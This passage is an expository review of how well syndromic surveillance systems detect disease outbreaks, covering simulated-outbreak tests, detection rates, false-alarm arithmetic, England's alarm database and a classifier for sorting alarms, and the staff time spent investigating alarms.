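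Natural outbreaks are more common, but the official record of them is a biased standard for testing a detection system. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* points out that officials never investigate some real outbreaks and miss others. When researchers ran one algorithm over a year of old laboratory records for two pathogens, they found three outbreaks that nobody had recognised at the time. A test that relied on the official list would have counted all three as false alarms.

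### Testing with simulated outbreaks

To find out how large an outbreak must be before a system detects it, researchers add simulated outbreaks, called injects, to real patient counts. Following the procedure that Mandl and colleagues describe, they choose the number of extra patients, the number of days, and the pattern of arrivals. A five-day inject might add ten patients every day, or 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on successive days. The researchers then run the detection method one day at a time and record whether and when it raises an alarm. They repeat the test with the inject on other dates, so that the same outbreak coincides with quiet weeks, busy Mondays and the flu season. To compare methods fairly, they first adjust each method's threshold so that all have the same false-alarm rate.

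The range of outbreak sizes worth testing depends on the method's usual forecast error, because nearly every method misses an outbreak much smaller than that error and detects one much larger. For a hospital with about 140 visits a day and a forecast error with a standard deviation of 20, Mandl and colleagues recommend testing simulated outbreaks that add 0 to 40 visits a day.

Injects also have weaknesses. Real patients may not arrive in the pattern the researchers chose. The extra cases go straight into the count, so the test doesn't cover errors that a hospital's software might make when assigning patients to syndromes. The method also treats the original data as free of outbreaks, so an alarm about a real outbreak in those data counts as false. That assumption is almost certainly true for bioterrorism but not for flu or stomach bugs. The English service plans to use both recorded outbreaks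 and injects to check *DiD IT?*, a newer tool for estimating the size of local incidents.

### Size relative to ordinary variation

In one of the earliest tests, *Statistical issues in syndromic surveillance systems* (Stoto, 2002) added 18 patients with flu-like illness to the daily counts of a single hospital's emergency department. In a fast outbreak, the patients arrived over three days, in groups of 3, 6 and 9. In a slow outbreak, they arrived over nine days.

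Outside the flu season, each of four detection methods had about a 50% chance of raising an alarm by the second day of the fast outbreak. By then nine extra patients had arrived, three times the hospital's daily average, according to Issues in Science and Technology. By the third day the chance was close to 100%. The slow outbreak was harder to detect, and even the methods that combine several days of data had only about a 20% chance by day six and a 50% chance by day nine.

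An outbreak as small as nine patients was detectable only because the hospital normally saw about three such patients a day. A citywide system would probably miss it. If daily counts vary only by chance, their standard deviation is the square root of their mean. Six extra patients in one day are then 3.5 standard deviations above the mean at a single hospital (6/√3), but only 1.1 in the pooled count from ten such hospitals (6/√30). If all ten hospitals had six extra patients, the pooled excess would be 11 standard deviations. Mandl and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added simulated outbreaks to data from two real hospitals. Combining the data worked better when an outbreak affected both hospitals equally, while analyzing each hospital separately worked better when it affected only one.

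New York's health department ran a much larger test. Mathes and colleagues made 300 copies of two years of citywide data and added one simulated outbreak to each. Many of these outbreaks were very small compared with the normal counts.

| Syndrome | Normal visits per day | Standard deviation | Extra visits per inject day: average | Extra visits per inject day: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | 144 | 42 | 6 | 1–86 |
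| Vomiting | 287 | 66 | 7 | 1–110 |
| Influenza-like illness | 187 | 87 | 10 | 1–205 |
| Fever/flu | 563 | 113 | 17 | 1–315 |
| Respiratory | 793 | 218 | 20 | 1–343 |

The average inject raised the daily count by about 2% to 5%, far less than the counts vary on their own. Some injects put all their patients into one day, while others spread them over as long as a month.

The researchers set every method to 95% specificity, or one false alarm every 20 outbreak-free days. At that setting, the best citywide method, Holt-Winters smoothing, detected 19% of the injected outbreaks. The modified C2 detected 13%, and CUSUM detected less than 2%.

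Methods that look for clusters on a map did worse. The team tested them on 120 injects of respiratory illness, which typically affected about three zip codes and added about two patients a day to each. An average zip code had four respiratory visits a day, with a standard deviation of five. The best method, a spatial scan statistic, detected 3% of the injects and 8% of the largest ones. The space-time permutation scan, which had found the Bronx cluster in 2003, detected none.

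The study's results by size are more informative than its overall figures. When all the extra patients came on one day, Holt-Winters detected 30% of small injects, 65% of medium ones and 95% of large ones. Its rate was at least 27% for every combination of size and pattern, so these rates cannot average to the reported overall rate of 19%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The exact overall rate is therefore doubtful, but both sets of numbers show poor detection of small outbreaks.

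In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real counts from nine Seattle-area emergency departments, starting each one on 183 different dates. They allowed only one alarm per 100 days. The best method, a regression with terms for the weekday, month and holidays, detected 54% of the outbreaks. For outbreaks of the same size, it detected 85% in a syndrome with two visits a day but only 28% in one with 60.

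The New York and Seattle results agree more closely when the size of a one-day outbreak is measured in standard deviations of the normal daily count.

| One-day inject | Size in standard deviations | Alarm setting | Detected by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, small | 1 | 1 false alarm in 20 days | 30% |
| New York, medium | 2 | 1 false alarm in 20 days | 65% |
| New York, large | 3 | 1 false alarm in 20 days | 95% |
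| Seattle, 20 extra flu-like visits | 2.0 | 1 alarm in 100 days | 46% |
| Seattle, 35 extra flu-like visits | 3.5 | 1 alarm in 100 days | 84% |

An excess of two standard deviations was detected about half the time, and detection became reliable at three or more. Seattle's stricter threshold meant an outbreak had to be larger to have the same chance of detection. Jackson and colleagues chose this threshold because they thought staff would learn to ignore alarms as frequent as those in earlier studies, around one every 20 to 30 days.

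Noisy counts also make outbreaks harder to detect in smaller systems. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reports that the Solomon Islands' national system detected 11.8% of simulated outbreaks that caused a small rise in patients and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one. Detection was worst at clinics whose normal counts varied most.

In New York, fewer than 7% of alarms corresponded to an inject, whichever method the researchers used. This was largely due to the test's design. Each copy of the data had 730 days and one inject, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms. Even if a method always detected the inject and raised one alarm for it, only about 1 in 37 alarms, or 3%, would be correct. Real outbreaks in the original data lowered the percentage further, because alarms about them counted as false.

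### Real outbreaks in five cities

The best-known favourable result comes from a military research programme that ran from 2001 to 2004. *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation*, by Siegrist and Pavlin, describes a contest in which research teams searched for outbreaks in 23 months of real records from Norfolk, Pensacola, Charleston, Seattle and Louisville. The records covered military and civilian outpatient visits and military prescriptions. A panel of doctors and epidemiologists identified the outbreaks in the records and marked when each began and when they would expect officials to notice it. The teams trained their methods on 14 months of data, then searched the remaining nine months without seeing the panel's answers.

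Those nine months contained 15 outbreaks, eight of respiratory illness and seven of stomach illness. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the best methods from all four teams found all eight respiratory outbreaks with thresholds that gave one false alarm every two to six weeks. Two teams typically detected them on the first day and the other two about three days later. The teams typically found six of the seven stomach outbreaks, within one to three days. On average, the alarms came more than 18 days before the date the panel expected officials to notice the outbreaks.

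These outbreaks were much easier to find than New York's injects. They affected whole metropolitan areas, and many were broad seasonal waves, including ordinary rises in winter illness. The panel had also identified them from the same data the algorithms used, with some help from a simple detection program, so an outbreak too small to stand out in the records could not get onto the list. Nobody checked with the local health departments whether the outbreaks had happened.

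The scoring was also generous. A method got credit for any alarm between the start of an outbreak and the date when officials should have noticed it, a period that averaged more than 18 days. A system that raised false alarms at random, once every two weeks on average, would have about a 74% chance of raising at least one in 18 days. At one every six weeks, the chance would still be 35%. Alarms within the first one to three days are much less likely to be luck, so the speed of detection is stronger evidence than the perfect score.

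Long injected outbreaks cause the same problem. Jackson and colleagues noticed that their methods sometimes did better on 32-day outbreaks than on shorter ones of the same size, even though the patients were spread more thinly. This happened because a random alarm was more likely to fall within the longer period.

### From sick people to counted patients

All these tests begin with people who have already sought care. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) instead starts with the infections. The researchers simulated a flu pandemic across England and a three-day contamination of a local water supply with *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite that caused the Milwaukee outbreak. For each, they estimated how many sick people would contact health services, how many of those services sent data to the national team,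 and how often staff would record the right complaint.

Syndromic surveillance counts only a small share of sick people. Of 100,000 people with pandemic flu, the central estimates are that 10,000 would see a family doctor. About 6,400 of them would go to practices that sent data, and doctors would record flu-like illness for only 6% of those, or 384 people. Only about 910 of the 100,000 would go to an emergency department. At the time, 7% of departments sent data, so with the same 6% recording rate, about four of these patients would be counted.

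The team added these patients to simulated versions of the normal counts and ran RAMMIE, England's detection method, on more than 70 million series. An outbreak counted as detected only if RAMMIE raised an alarm three days in a row, which almost eliminated chance detections. The table shows the results for a medium-speed pandemic, in which each case infects 2.25 others, and for outbreaks from contaminated water in a large city and a mostly rural area. About 1,300 people a day drank contaminated water in the medium water outbreak, and about 8,500 in the large one.

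| Data stream | Flu pandemic: day detected | Medium water outbreak, city | Medium water outbreak, rural area | Large water outbreak, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 61 | 24% | 76% | 84% |
| Out-of-hours doctors | 81 | 33% | 12% | 95% |
| NHS 111 calls | 79 | 0% | 23% | 52% |
| Emergency departments | 87 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every data stream detected every simulated pandemic, but not quickly. The family doctors' data raised the first alarm on day 61, and by then about 12,600 people in England had symptoms. The emergency departments' data raised an alarm on day 87, and by then the number was about 111,000. In a faster pandemic, with 2.93 new infections per case, the family doctors' data raised the alarm on day 47.

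Emergency department data, the mainstay of American syndromic surveillance, were of little use for detecting the water outbreaks because so few people with diarrhoea go to an emergency department. Almost half a million people in the city, more than the estimated number who fell ill in Milwaukee, would have had to fall ill for the data to have an even chance of detecting the outbreak.

With the best data stream for each area, a water outbreak had to make 700 to 1,300 people ill to have a 50% chance of being detected. This is close to what researchers have found for real outbreaks. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Swedish study in which calls to a health line gave clear signals for outbreaks of more than 1,000 cases. Eight of the ten studies in the review used only past data, so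 they show that a signal was present, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time.

In the rural area, detection from out-of-hours doctors' data depended heavily on how many clinics reported. Only 7% of the area's out-of-hours service was sending data, which gave a 5% chance of detecting the smallest simulated outbreak, with about 850 people exposed a day. If the whole service had sent data, the chance would have been 93%.

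Germany has since built its own emergency department indicator for stomach infections. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* concludes that the indicator should help detect medium and large outbreaks, because its counts rise and fall about a week before laboratory reports do. This is good evidence that the indicator follows the national trend, but weaker evidence that it would reveal a local outbreak, which may hardly affect that trend.

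### Outbreaks hidden by the flu season

Stoto's results for the single hospital hold only outside the flu season. In winter, the threshold has to allow for flu. When the same 18 patients arrived over three days in winter, the chance of detecting the outbreak by the third day was 3% to 19%, depending on the method, compared with nearly 100% at other times of year. When they arrived over nine days, no method had a 10% chance of detecting it.

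A much larger attack could also go unnoticed in winter. *Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks* (Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer, 2005) discusses a simulation of anthrax releases at a large shopping mall. In the simulation, a surveillance system based on one health insurer's patients missed 13% of summer releases and 47% of winter ones.

For the simulated English pandemics, the season changed the detection time by only about a week. In the fastest scenario, detection from family doctors' data took an average of 40 days for an outbreak that began on 1 July and 47 days for one that began on 1 November. The July outbreak becomes detectable around 10 August, when few people have flu-like illness and the threshold is low, whereas by mid-December winter illness has already raised the normal count and the threshold. The water outbreaks showed little seasonal pattern.

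Winter hinders detection much less here because a pandemic keeps growing. If cases double every four days, an outbreak needs only four more days to reach a threshold twice as high. Stoto's outbreak stopped at 18 patients, too few to reach the higher threshold. A busy season therefore delays detection of an epidemic that is still spreading, but it can completely hide an outbreak of limited size, such as one caused by a single release of anthrax.

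Seasonal illness makes outbreaks harder to detect because it comes in waves, as well as because it is common. In *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak surveillance systems*, Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026) simulated measles outbreaks among other illnesses that cause fever and rash. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of outbreaks detected and the share of alarms that were correct. When the other illnesses occurred at a steady rate, accuracy was about 90%, even with diagnostic tests that were wrong 10% to 15% of the time. When the same average number of other illnesses came in epidemic waves, and these were much more common than measles, accuracy with the imperfect tests fell to 80% or less. It stayed above 90% with a perfect test, which removed the other illnesses from the count, but a syndromic system has no such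 test.

### Between detectable and obvious

Stoto concluded in Issues in Science and Technology that an outbreak takes days to produce enough cases for an alarm unless it is exceptionally large, in which case people would notice it without special software. The range of outbreak sizes for which syndromic surveillance helps may therefore be narrow.

Jackson and colleagues' methods reliably detected large, sudden surges, which an alert doctor or an epidemiologist looking at a chart would probably notice anyway. The methods were unreliable for small and slowly growing outbreaks, where help would be most useful.

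Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, compared detection by syndromic surveillance alarms with detection by doctors. They simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax around Norfolk, Virginia. The average number of people infected ranged from 15,000 to 49,000, depending on the amount released. The model followed the victims through their illness, their visits to doctors and any blood tests. It counted the first positive blood culture as detection by doctors, which happened about four days after the release on average.

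The result depended heavily on how many false alarms the health department would accept. At one every ten days, syndromic surveillance detected 51% to 59% of attacks before doctors did, with an average lead of about a day. At one every 40 days, it detected only 19% to 28% first, with an average lead of eight hours. Some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could eliminate that lead. But delaying treatment by a single day after such an attack can cause thousands of deaths, so even a short lead would be valuable if officials acted on it at once.

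Kaufmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the shopping mall. If about 19,000 people caught anthrax, more than 100 would fall ill on the second day, and a doctor could have a confirmed diagnosis by day four. The surveillance system had only a 20% chance of raising an alarm by then, and a 50% chance by day five.

Anthrax is a hard test for syndromic surveillance because one positive blood culture is enough to reveal the attack. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* explains how surveillance could detect it first. Early anthrax can look like an ordinary viral illness for several days. If many people visit doctors during that time and go home with a diagnosis of "viral syndrome", the increase in visits could set off an alarm before anyone is ill enough for a doctor to order a blood culture. Investigators could then take blood from several patients and have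 a presumptive diagnosis within 18 hours.

The strongest evidence that the detectable size of an outbreak varies widely comes from diseases that doctors rarely test for. Ordinary surveillance almost completely missed Milwaukee's outbreak, which made about 403,000 people ill. The English simulations, by contrast, suggest that a system with good data from family doctors has an even chance of detecting a water outbreak that makes about 1,000 people ill.

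An experiment with real patients also suggests that better use of symptoms could widen the range of outbreaks a system can detect. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* describes adding 2,787 emergency patients with respiratory symptoms from September 2014 to the data for March 2015, when flu and several other respiratory viruses were circulating. The system raised an alarm on the second day, after only 152 of the added patients had arrived, and raised none on the March data alone. This was a favourable test, since the system had already flagged an unusual outbreak in September, when these patients first came in. But it shows that an outbreak can stand out in a busy season if its patients differ from those with the usual winter illnesses.

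Even where the range is wide, the alarm may come too late to be useful. The smallest water outbreaks that the English system could detect took 18 to 21 days to trigger an alarm. The contamination in those simulations lasted three days, so it had ended more than two weeks before the alarm.

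## Why do so few alarms need action, and what does checking them cost?

Outbreaks are so rare that even a good detection method produces mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm corresponds to a real outbreak, which is the positive predictive value:

P(outbreak | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, b is the share of days with an outbreak, and f is the share of outbreak-free days with a false alarm. Suppose a city watches a single series and has one outbreak a year, lasting one day. Its system has 80% sensitivity and a 1% daily false-alarm rate. In an average year it raises 0.8 real alarms and 3.64 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is 0.8/4.44, or 18%.

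A perfectly sensitive system would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 22%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 69% if sensitivity stayed the same, but the higher alarm threshold this requires would miss more outbreaks. The share falls as the event gets rarer, and for an attack that happens once in 50 years, about 0.4% of alarms would be real with the original settings.

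### Many series at once

Health departments watch many data series. If the city in the example watches 100 of them, and the yearly outbreak appears in only one, it gets on average about 365 false alarms a year and still only 0.8 real ones. About 1 alarm in 460 is now real, although each test is as accurate as before.

The same thing happens across a country. The earlier example of 3,000 US counties, with three false alarms a day in total, assumed that each county's system analysed one data series. Issues in Science and Technology points out that each system might analyse ten or more. With ten, the country would have 30 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 a year. Even if the systems also detected 100 real outbreaks a year, more than 99% of alarms would be false.

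If each of n independent series has a probability α of a false alarm on a given day, the probability of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − (1 − α)^n. At α = 0.05, a false alarm is more likely than not with just 14 series. Burkom, Murphy and colleagues discuss ways to control this problem in *Public Health Monitoring Tools for Multiple Data Streams*.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of series. With 12,000 series and α = 0.05, each series is tested at a significance level of about 0.000004. If counts follow a bell curve, this raises the alarm threshold from 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to about 4.5. An outbreak that adds three standard deviations to a day's count would cross the original threshold 91% of the time but the corrected one only 7%.

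A less strict rule limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the day's p-values (the probability of a count at least that high by chance) from smallest to largest, and compares the one in position j with j·α/n. Suppose five series have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6. With α = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 for every series, so the first two raise an alarm. Under the ranked rule, the threshold for the third is 3 × 0.05/5 = 0.03, so it raises an alarm too. The gain may be small in practice, since the ranked rule raised alarms only slightly more often when Burkom and colleagues tried both rules on 12 series of real counts.

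Another approach is to combine series that bear on the same question, such as whether stomach illness is spreading. Suppose emergency visits, clinic appointments and drug sales each have a p-value of 0.06. None would raise an alarm alone at a threshold of 0.05, but together they would under Fisher's method. It multiplies the p-values and calculates how often chance would give a product that small, which here gives a combined p-value of about 0.01. This assumes that the three series are independent. If they tend to rise together for ordinary reasons, the combined result exaggerates the evidence.

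### Chance, faulty data and ordinary winters

Chance does not explain all unhelpful alarms. In its first year, New York's system raised 43 alarms for local clusters of fever or respiratory illness, while Heffernan and colleagues expected 7 by chance. Their figure appears to count one analysis per syndrome each day, but the health department ran two, one by hospital and one by home zip code. About 15 therefore seems a better estimate, which still leaves most of the alarms unexplained. None of the 43 lasted more than a day in the same area, and investigators did not confirm any as an outbreak.

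Some alarms come from errors in the data. In *Should We Be Worried*, Terry, Ostrowsky and Huang describe the first nine months of a system in Westchester County, New York. The program identified fever by searching for strings such as "hot" and "temp", so it also counted "gunshot" and "attempted suicide" as fever. In some syndromes, three complaints could set off an alarm, so one or two errors could help trigger one. Every patient list that staff reviewed contained at least one term that could put a complaint in the wrong syndrome.

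A count can also rise because people change their behavior, such as when they buy more drugs because pharmacies offer discounts. During the SARS scare of March 2003, New York investigators interviewed five patients from a cluster of fever visits, and one had gone to the emergency department because of the news coverage.

Other alarms pick up illness that is real but expected. Of the 22 citywide fever alarms in New York's first year, 21 came at the peak of the flu season. The first may be useful because it shows that flu has arrived, but the later ones mostly repeat that information.

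Raising the threshold works well only against alarms caused by chance. A faulty search term or a flu epidemic can push a count far above any threshold that would still be useful for detecting outbreaks.

### England's 67,505 alarms

*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that syndromic systems outside England often rely on expert opinion to sort their alarms and leave little documentation. England kept a database of every alarm and what staff decided about it. On a typical day at the time of the study, RAMMIE, the English detection method, tested more than 12,000 series and raised about 100 alarms, so fewer than 1% of series triggered one.

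From August 2013 to October 2015 the database recorded 67,505 alarms. Staff judged that 62 of them (0.09%) needed public-health action and another 380 (0.56%) needed monitoring. They took no action on the other 67,063. On average, staff identified one alarm that needed action for every 1,089 recorded, or about one every two weeks.

The English team developed its review process for the 2012 Olympics. The *Syndromic Surveillance London 2012 report* explains that a daily list of uninterpreted alarms would have been of little use to the people in charge of responding to incidents. The process has two stages:

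1. An analyst gives the alarm a score from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: how large the excess is, whether the alarm is a repeat, whether other systems show the same thing, and whether it goes against the national trend. If the total is high enough, the analyst usually refers the alarm to a consultant epidemiologist.
2. The epidemiologist considers whether the rise is unusual for the season, whether the cases cluster in an unusual place, whether they are mostly in one age group, and whether the illness is more severe than usual. The answers add to the score, and the final decision is alert, monitor or no action.

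The database has second-stage answers for only about 570 alarms, or fewer than 1 in 100, so analysts dismissed nearly all alarms at the first stage. Alarms that became alerts had an average first-stage score of 6.8 out of 12, compared with 5.0 for those that led to no action. Besides the score, analysts could consider things the form did not record, such as a conversation with a local epidemiologist.

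The 0.1% is not England's positive predictive value. A dismissed alarm may have reflected a real but expected rise in illness. One event can also set off several alarms, because it may last for days and appear in local, regional and national counts. The decisions may also have been wrong. The researchers treated 66,913 blank decision fields as "no action", and they acknowledge that nobody knows for certain which alarms should have become alerts.

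Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems*, explain why a better figure is hard to get. Calculating a positive predictive value requires a complete list of real events, and no such list exists for a service that watches for everything from heatwaves to new diseases. Respiratory illness sometimes rises in autumn without a matching rise in laboratory reports. An alarm about such a rise might be false, or it might reflect something the laboratories missed.

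### Could a program do the sorting?

Lake and colleagues used the database to test whether a program could help with these decisions. Their simplest method, a naive Bayes classifier, uses 25 attributes of each alarm, such as the syndrome, the region and the review scores. It calculates how often each attribute occurs with each decision, then multiplies these frequencies to combine the evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an alarm becoming an alert start at 1 to 1,000. If 60% of alerts but 2% of dismissed alarms appear in several systems at once, seeing that attribute multiplies the odds by 30. A second attribute that is 20 times as common among alerts as among dismissed alarms raises the odds to 600 to 1,000, or a probability of about 38%. The method is called "naive" because it assumes the attributes are unrelated within each of the two groups. If two attributes reflect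 the same fact, the method counts that fact twice.

The researchers divided the records into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

| Staff decision | Classifier: alert | Classifier: monitor | Classifier: no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 22 | 8 | 62 |
| Monitor | 42 | 269 | 69 | 380 |
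| No action | 30 | 469 | 66,564 | 67,063 |

The classifier classified 99.1% of the alarms correctly, but a program that always answered "no action" would have been correct for 99.3%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when almost every case has the same answer.

The classifier correctly identified 32 of the 62 alerts. When the researchers counted alerts and monitoring together, it identified 365 of 442 (82.6%). It flagged 864 alarms in all. Reviewing only those would have cut the staff's workload to 1.3% of the original, but they would have missed 77 alarms that their colleagues thought worth acting on or watching, including eight alerts.

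Even that saving is overstated, because much of the information the classifier used came from the human review. The most informative attribute was whether the analyst had called in the epidemiologist, and the second-stage scores were also important. The test therefore shows that a review's outcome is fairly predictable once most of the review is done, but not that a program could have picked out the same 864 alarms before anyone had looked at them.

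More complex classifiers made a different trade-off. One raised only 13 alerts, matching 11 of the staff's decisions and missing the other 51. Lake and colleagues preferred the naive version because it found more of the alerts. They recommended it as an aid to making decisions and training new analysts, but did not recommend letting it decide alone. The service exists partly to detect threats that have never occurred before, and a program that learns from past decisions has no examples of them.

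### New York's alarms for stomach illness

The English record shows how many alarms staff dismissed, but not how many outbreaks occurred without an alarm. New York's health department studied both. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed every alarm for vomiting or diarrhoea from November 2001 to August 2004, then compared them with the outbreaks of stomach illness the department investigated in the same period.

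Of the 236 alarms, 98 were citywide and 138 were spatial, meaning they flagged a cluster around a hospital or zip code. Seventy-three of the citywide alarms came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, two common causes of stomach illness. The department believed that another citywide rise, after the blackout of August 2003, was also real. Investigators did not link any of the spatial alarms to an outbreak.

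During the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks, each with at least ten people ill. Syndromic surveillance detected none of them. In 36, few or none of the patients went to an emergency department. In two others, many patients were visitors who had left New York before they fell ill. Patients from the other 11 went to the city's emergency departments, but some chose hospitals that were not sending data, and some arrived over several days or weeks. In two outbreaks, staff recorded a whole group under a label such as "school incident", which did not match any syndrome.

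Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues traced one such failure patient by patient in *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*. In December 2002 a nursing home reported that 80 of its 320 residents had stomach illness. It had apparently sent 15 of them to a hospital that took part in the system, but the system raised no alarm. Investigators found charts for 13. Four had arrived a day or two after the others, and two of the remaining nine had gone in for heart trouble or fainting. The other seven had symptoms of stomach illness, but the hospital had entered the ambulance service's codes, such as "sick" and "multiple casualty incident", instead of their complaints, so the program did not count them.

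A school outbreak shows why better data would not have been enough. About 150 children fell ill with vomiting and diarrhoea, and 65 went to the same emergency department, which was not sending data to the surveillance system. A doctor there telephoned the health department that day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and reran the usual analyses as if it had been taking part.

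On the first day, the system would have raised one alarm, for six diarrhoea visits from the school's zip code where 0.2 were expected. The probability of this by chance was less than 1 in 1,000, but the department would probably not have investigated, because six patients is a small cluster and the alarm ranked only 25th among the 138 spatial alarms. At the hospital level there were 29 visits where 16 were expected, which was not quite enough for an alarm. The system would have raised no alarm on the second day.

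The usual analyses diluted the outbreak by including patients of all ages and by counting some of the sick children under vomiting and others under diarrhoea. When the researchers looked only at ages 5 to 17, alarms appeared on both days. On the second day there were nine diarrhoea visits at the hospital, compared with an expected two, and 13 vomiting visits from the zip code, compared with an expected four.

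Balter and colleagues simulated running separate analyses for four age groups, and counting vomiting and diarrhoea both separately and together. This would have added 296 alarms a year, including the one about the school, to the about 86 that the system was already producing. The department would have had more than four times as many alarms to check.

### What an investigation involves

An alarm signals an excess of cases but does not show which patients account for it. If a hospital that usually has 50 patients with flu-like illness has 55, nobody can tell which five are the extra ones, so investigators have to consider all 55.

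In New York, a medical epidemiologist starts by checking the list of patients for duplicates, coding errors, and similarities in age, address or complaint, then calls the hospital to ask whether staff have noticed anything unusual. The department also checks ambulance calls and pharmacy sales, and some hospitals can send a list of patients who have arrived since midnight. If the rise seems to be continuing, staff may read medical charts, telephone patients, or go to the hospital to interview people and collect specimens.

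The response to the fever cluster during the SARS scare involved nearly all these steps. On 16 March 2003, four days after the World Health Organization's global alert, two hospitals in a predominantly Asian neighbourhood had 23 fever visits where the system had predicted about seven. The next day a doctor from the health department tried to call 16 patients. The five who answered were all getting better. The others did not pick up or had given numbers that did not work. Staff visited one of the hospitals on two successive days, read 16 sets of records, and found no links between the patients and no sign of SARS. The number of visits fell, and the department never learned what had caused the cluster.

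Finding a cause usually requires a specimen, and by the time an alarm sounds most patients have gone home. Emergency doctors have little reason to order a test that will not change the treatment. In February 2004, after a citywide rise in vomiting and diarrhoea, the department sent 20 collection kits to five clinics. Specimens came back from ten children, but many were not good enough to test. The laboratory tested five for viruses and found norovirus in four. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had suggested that norovirus was circulating.

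Health departments often avoid this work by waiting a day or two to see whether the alarm repeats. Waiting takes little effort and is very effective at screening out alarms. In the first year of New York's system, no local cluster of fever or respiratory illness set off an alarm in the same area two days in a row, so this rule would have screened out all of them. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues write that seeing an alarm end is usually more reassuring than anything an immediate investigation finds.

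But speed is the main reason for syndromic surveillance, and each day of waiting uses up some of the time it gains. Waiting can also make a department miss a real outbreak. With the usual analyses, the school outbreak would have set off an alarm on the first day but not the second, so a department that waited for confirmation would have dismissed it.

### Staff time and attention

The best measurements suggest that investigating alarms takes fairly little staff time, at least in small systems. In Westchester County, nine people together spent about three hours a week on it. A doctor and an epidemiologist typically took 15 minutes to review an alarm, and following up a single patient's complaint took about half an hour. The system raised 59 alarms in nine months, or about 1.5 a week, so each alarm took roughly two hours of staff time. Staff investigated more than half of the alarms beyond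 the first review and found nothing important that other surveillance had missed. The lists of patients included 11 complaints of meningitis and one of encephalitis, but in all 12 cases the doctors had diagnosed something else.

*Evaluating real-time syndromic surveillance signals from ambulatory care data in four states* (2010) reports a similar workload for a system covering parts of California, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas. The system raised 62 alarms, which researchers grouped into 17 possible outbreaks. Health departments spent a median of 50 minutes on each, and at most eight hours. Two were real clusters of chickenpox, though neither was of public-health interest. Six more were plausible but unconfirmed, six were spurious, and nobody investigated the other three. The paper describes the number of false alarms as reasonable. Traditional surveillance found 124 clusters in the same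 period, typically of about six people, and the system detected none of them.

New York estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year to run, including routine follow-up, according to Issues in Science and Technology. That is about two cents per resident.

A system with many more alarms could not easily spend as long on each one. At Westchester's 15 minutes per alarm, England's 100 alarms a day would take 25 hours to check. The English analysts can keep up only by dismissing most alarms much faster than that. Elliot and colleagues put the number of alarms at just over 50 a day in 2024, a fall that came even though the service had grown.

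The evidence that false alarms make staff less attentive is much weaker than the evidence that they take up staff time. *Issues in Science and Technology* warns that too many false alarms desensitise the people who respond to them, and Jackson and colleagues chose a strict threshold in their Seattle tests for the same reason. This is plausible, but neither measured whether staff became slower or less careful as false alarms accumulated. There are some signs that follow-up can be patchy. New York had written records of only 20 investigations into its 236 alarms for stomach illness. *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic* reports that only 8 of 22 syndromic systems in Ontario had a response protocol. Neither figure shows that false alarms were the cause, since a busy department might document little anyway.

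### The case for a sensitive first stage

Defenders of syndromic surveillance reply that frequent false alarms are part of the design. Heffernan and colleagues compare their system to a smoke detector, which is useful only if someone responds promptly. On this view, a missed outbreak does far more harm than a wasted phone call, so the first stage should be sensitive and the second should sort the resulting alarms quickly. The number of alarms then depends on how many the staff can handle. New York set its threshold at a p-value of 0.01, or about one false alarm every 100 days for each syndrome, partly because this kept the number of investigations sustainable.

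The arithmetic supports this if the second stage is good. Suppose 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. If a quick review dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 8% of the remaining alarms are real, which is a reasonable share for a full investigation.

Staff can rule out many alarms with a phone call. *Measuring costs of data collection at village clinics by village doctors* describes a system in rural China that raised eight alarms in 15 months from 56 clinics. County staff ruled out five by telephone and visited the clinics for the other three. One of those three turned out to be an H1N1 flu infection, and staff began control measures while they were still investigating.

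A larger Chinese system had a higher share of its alarms confirmed than the systems in England or New York. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* reports that it raised 40 alarms in 15 months, 5 of which were outbreaks of chickenpox, flu or mumps. Four of the five came from one primary school. Staff at a school or village clinic know the small group of people they serve, so they can notice and explain an excess of illness more easily than staff in a city's emergency departments.

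The smoke-detector argument also works only if real outbreaks are among the many alarms. In New York, the department had 236 alarms to check, but none came from the 49 known local outbreaks of stomach illness, so better sorting could not have found them. The system missed these outbreaks mostly because the patients never appeared in the data.

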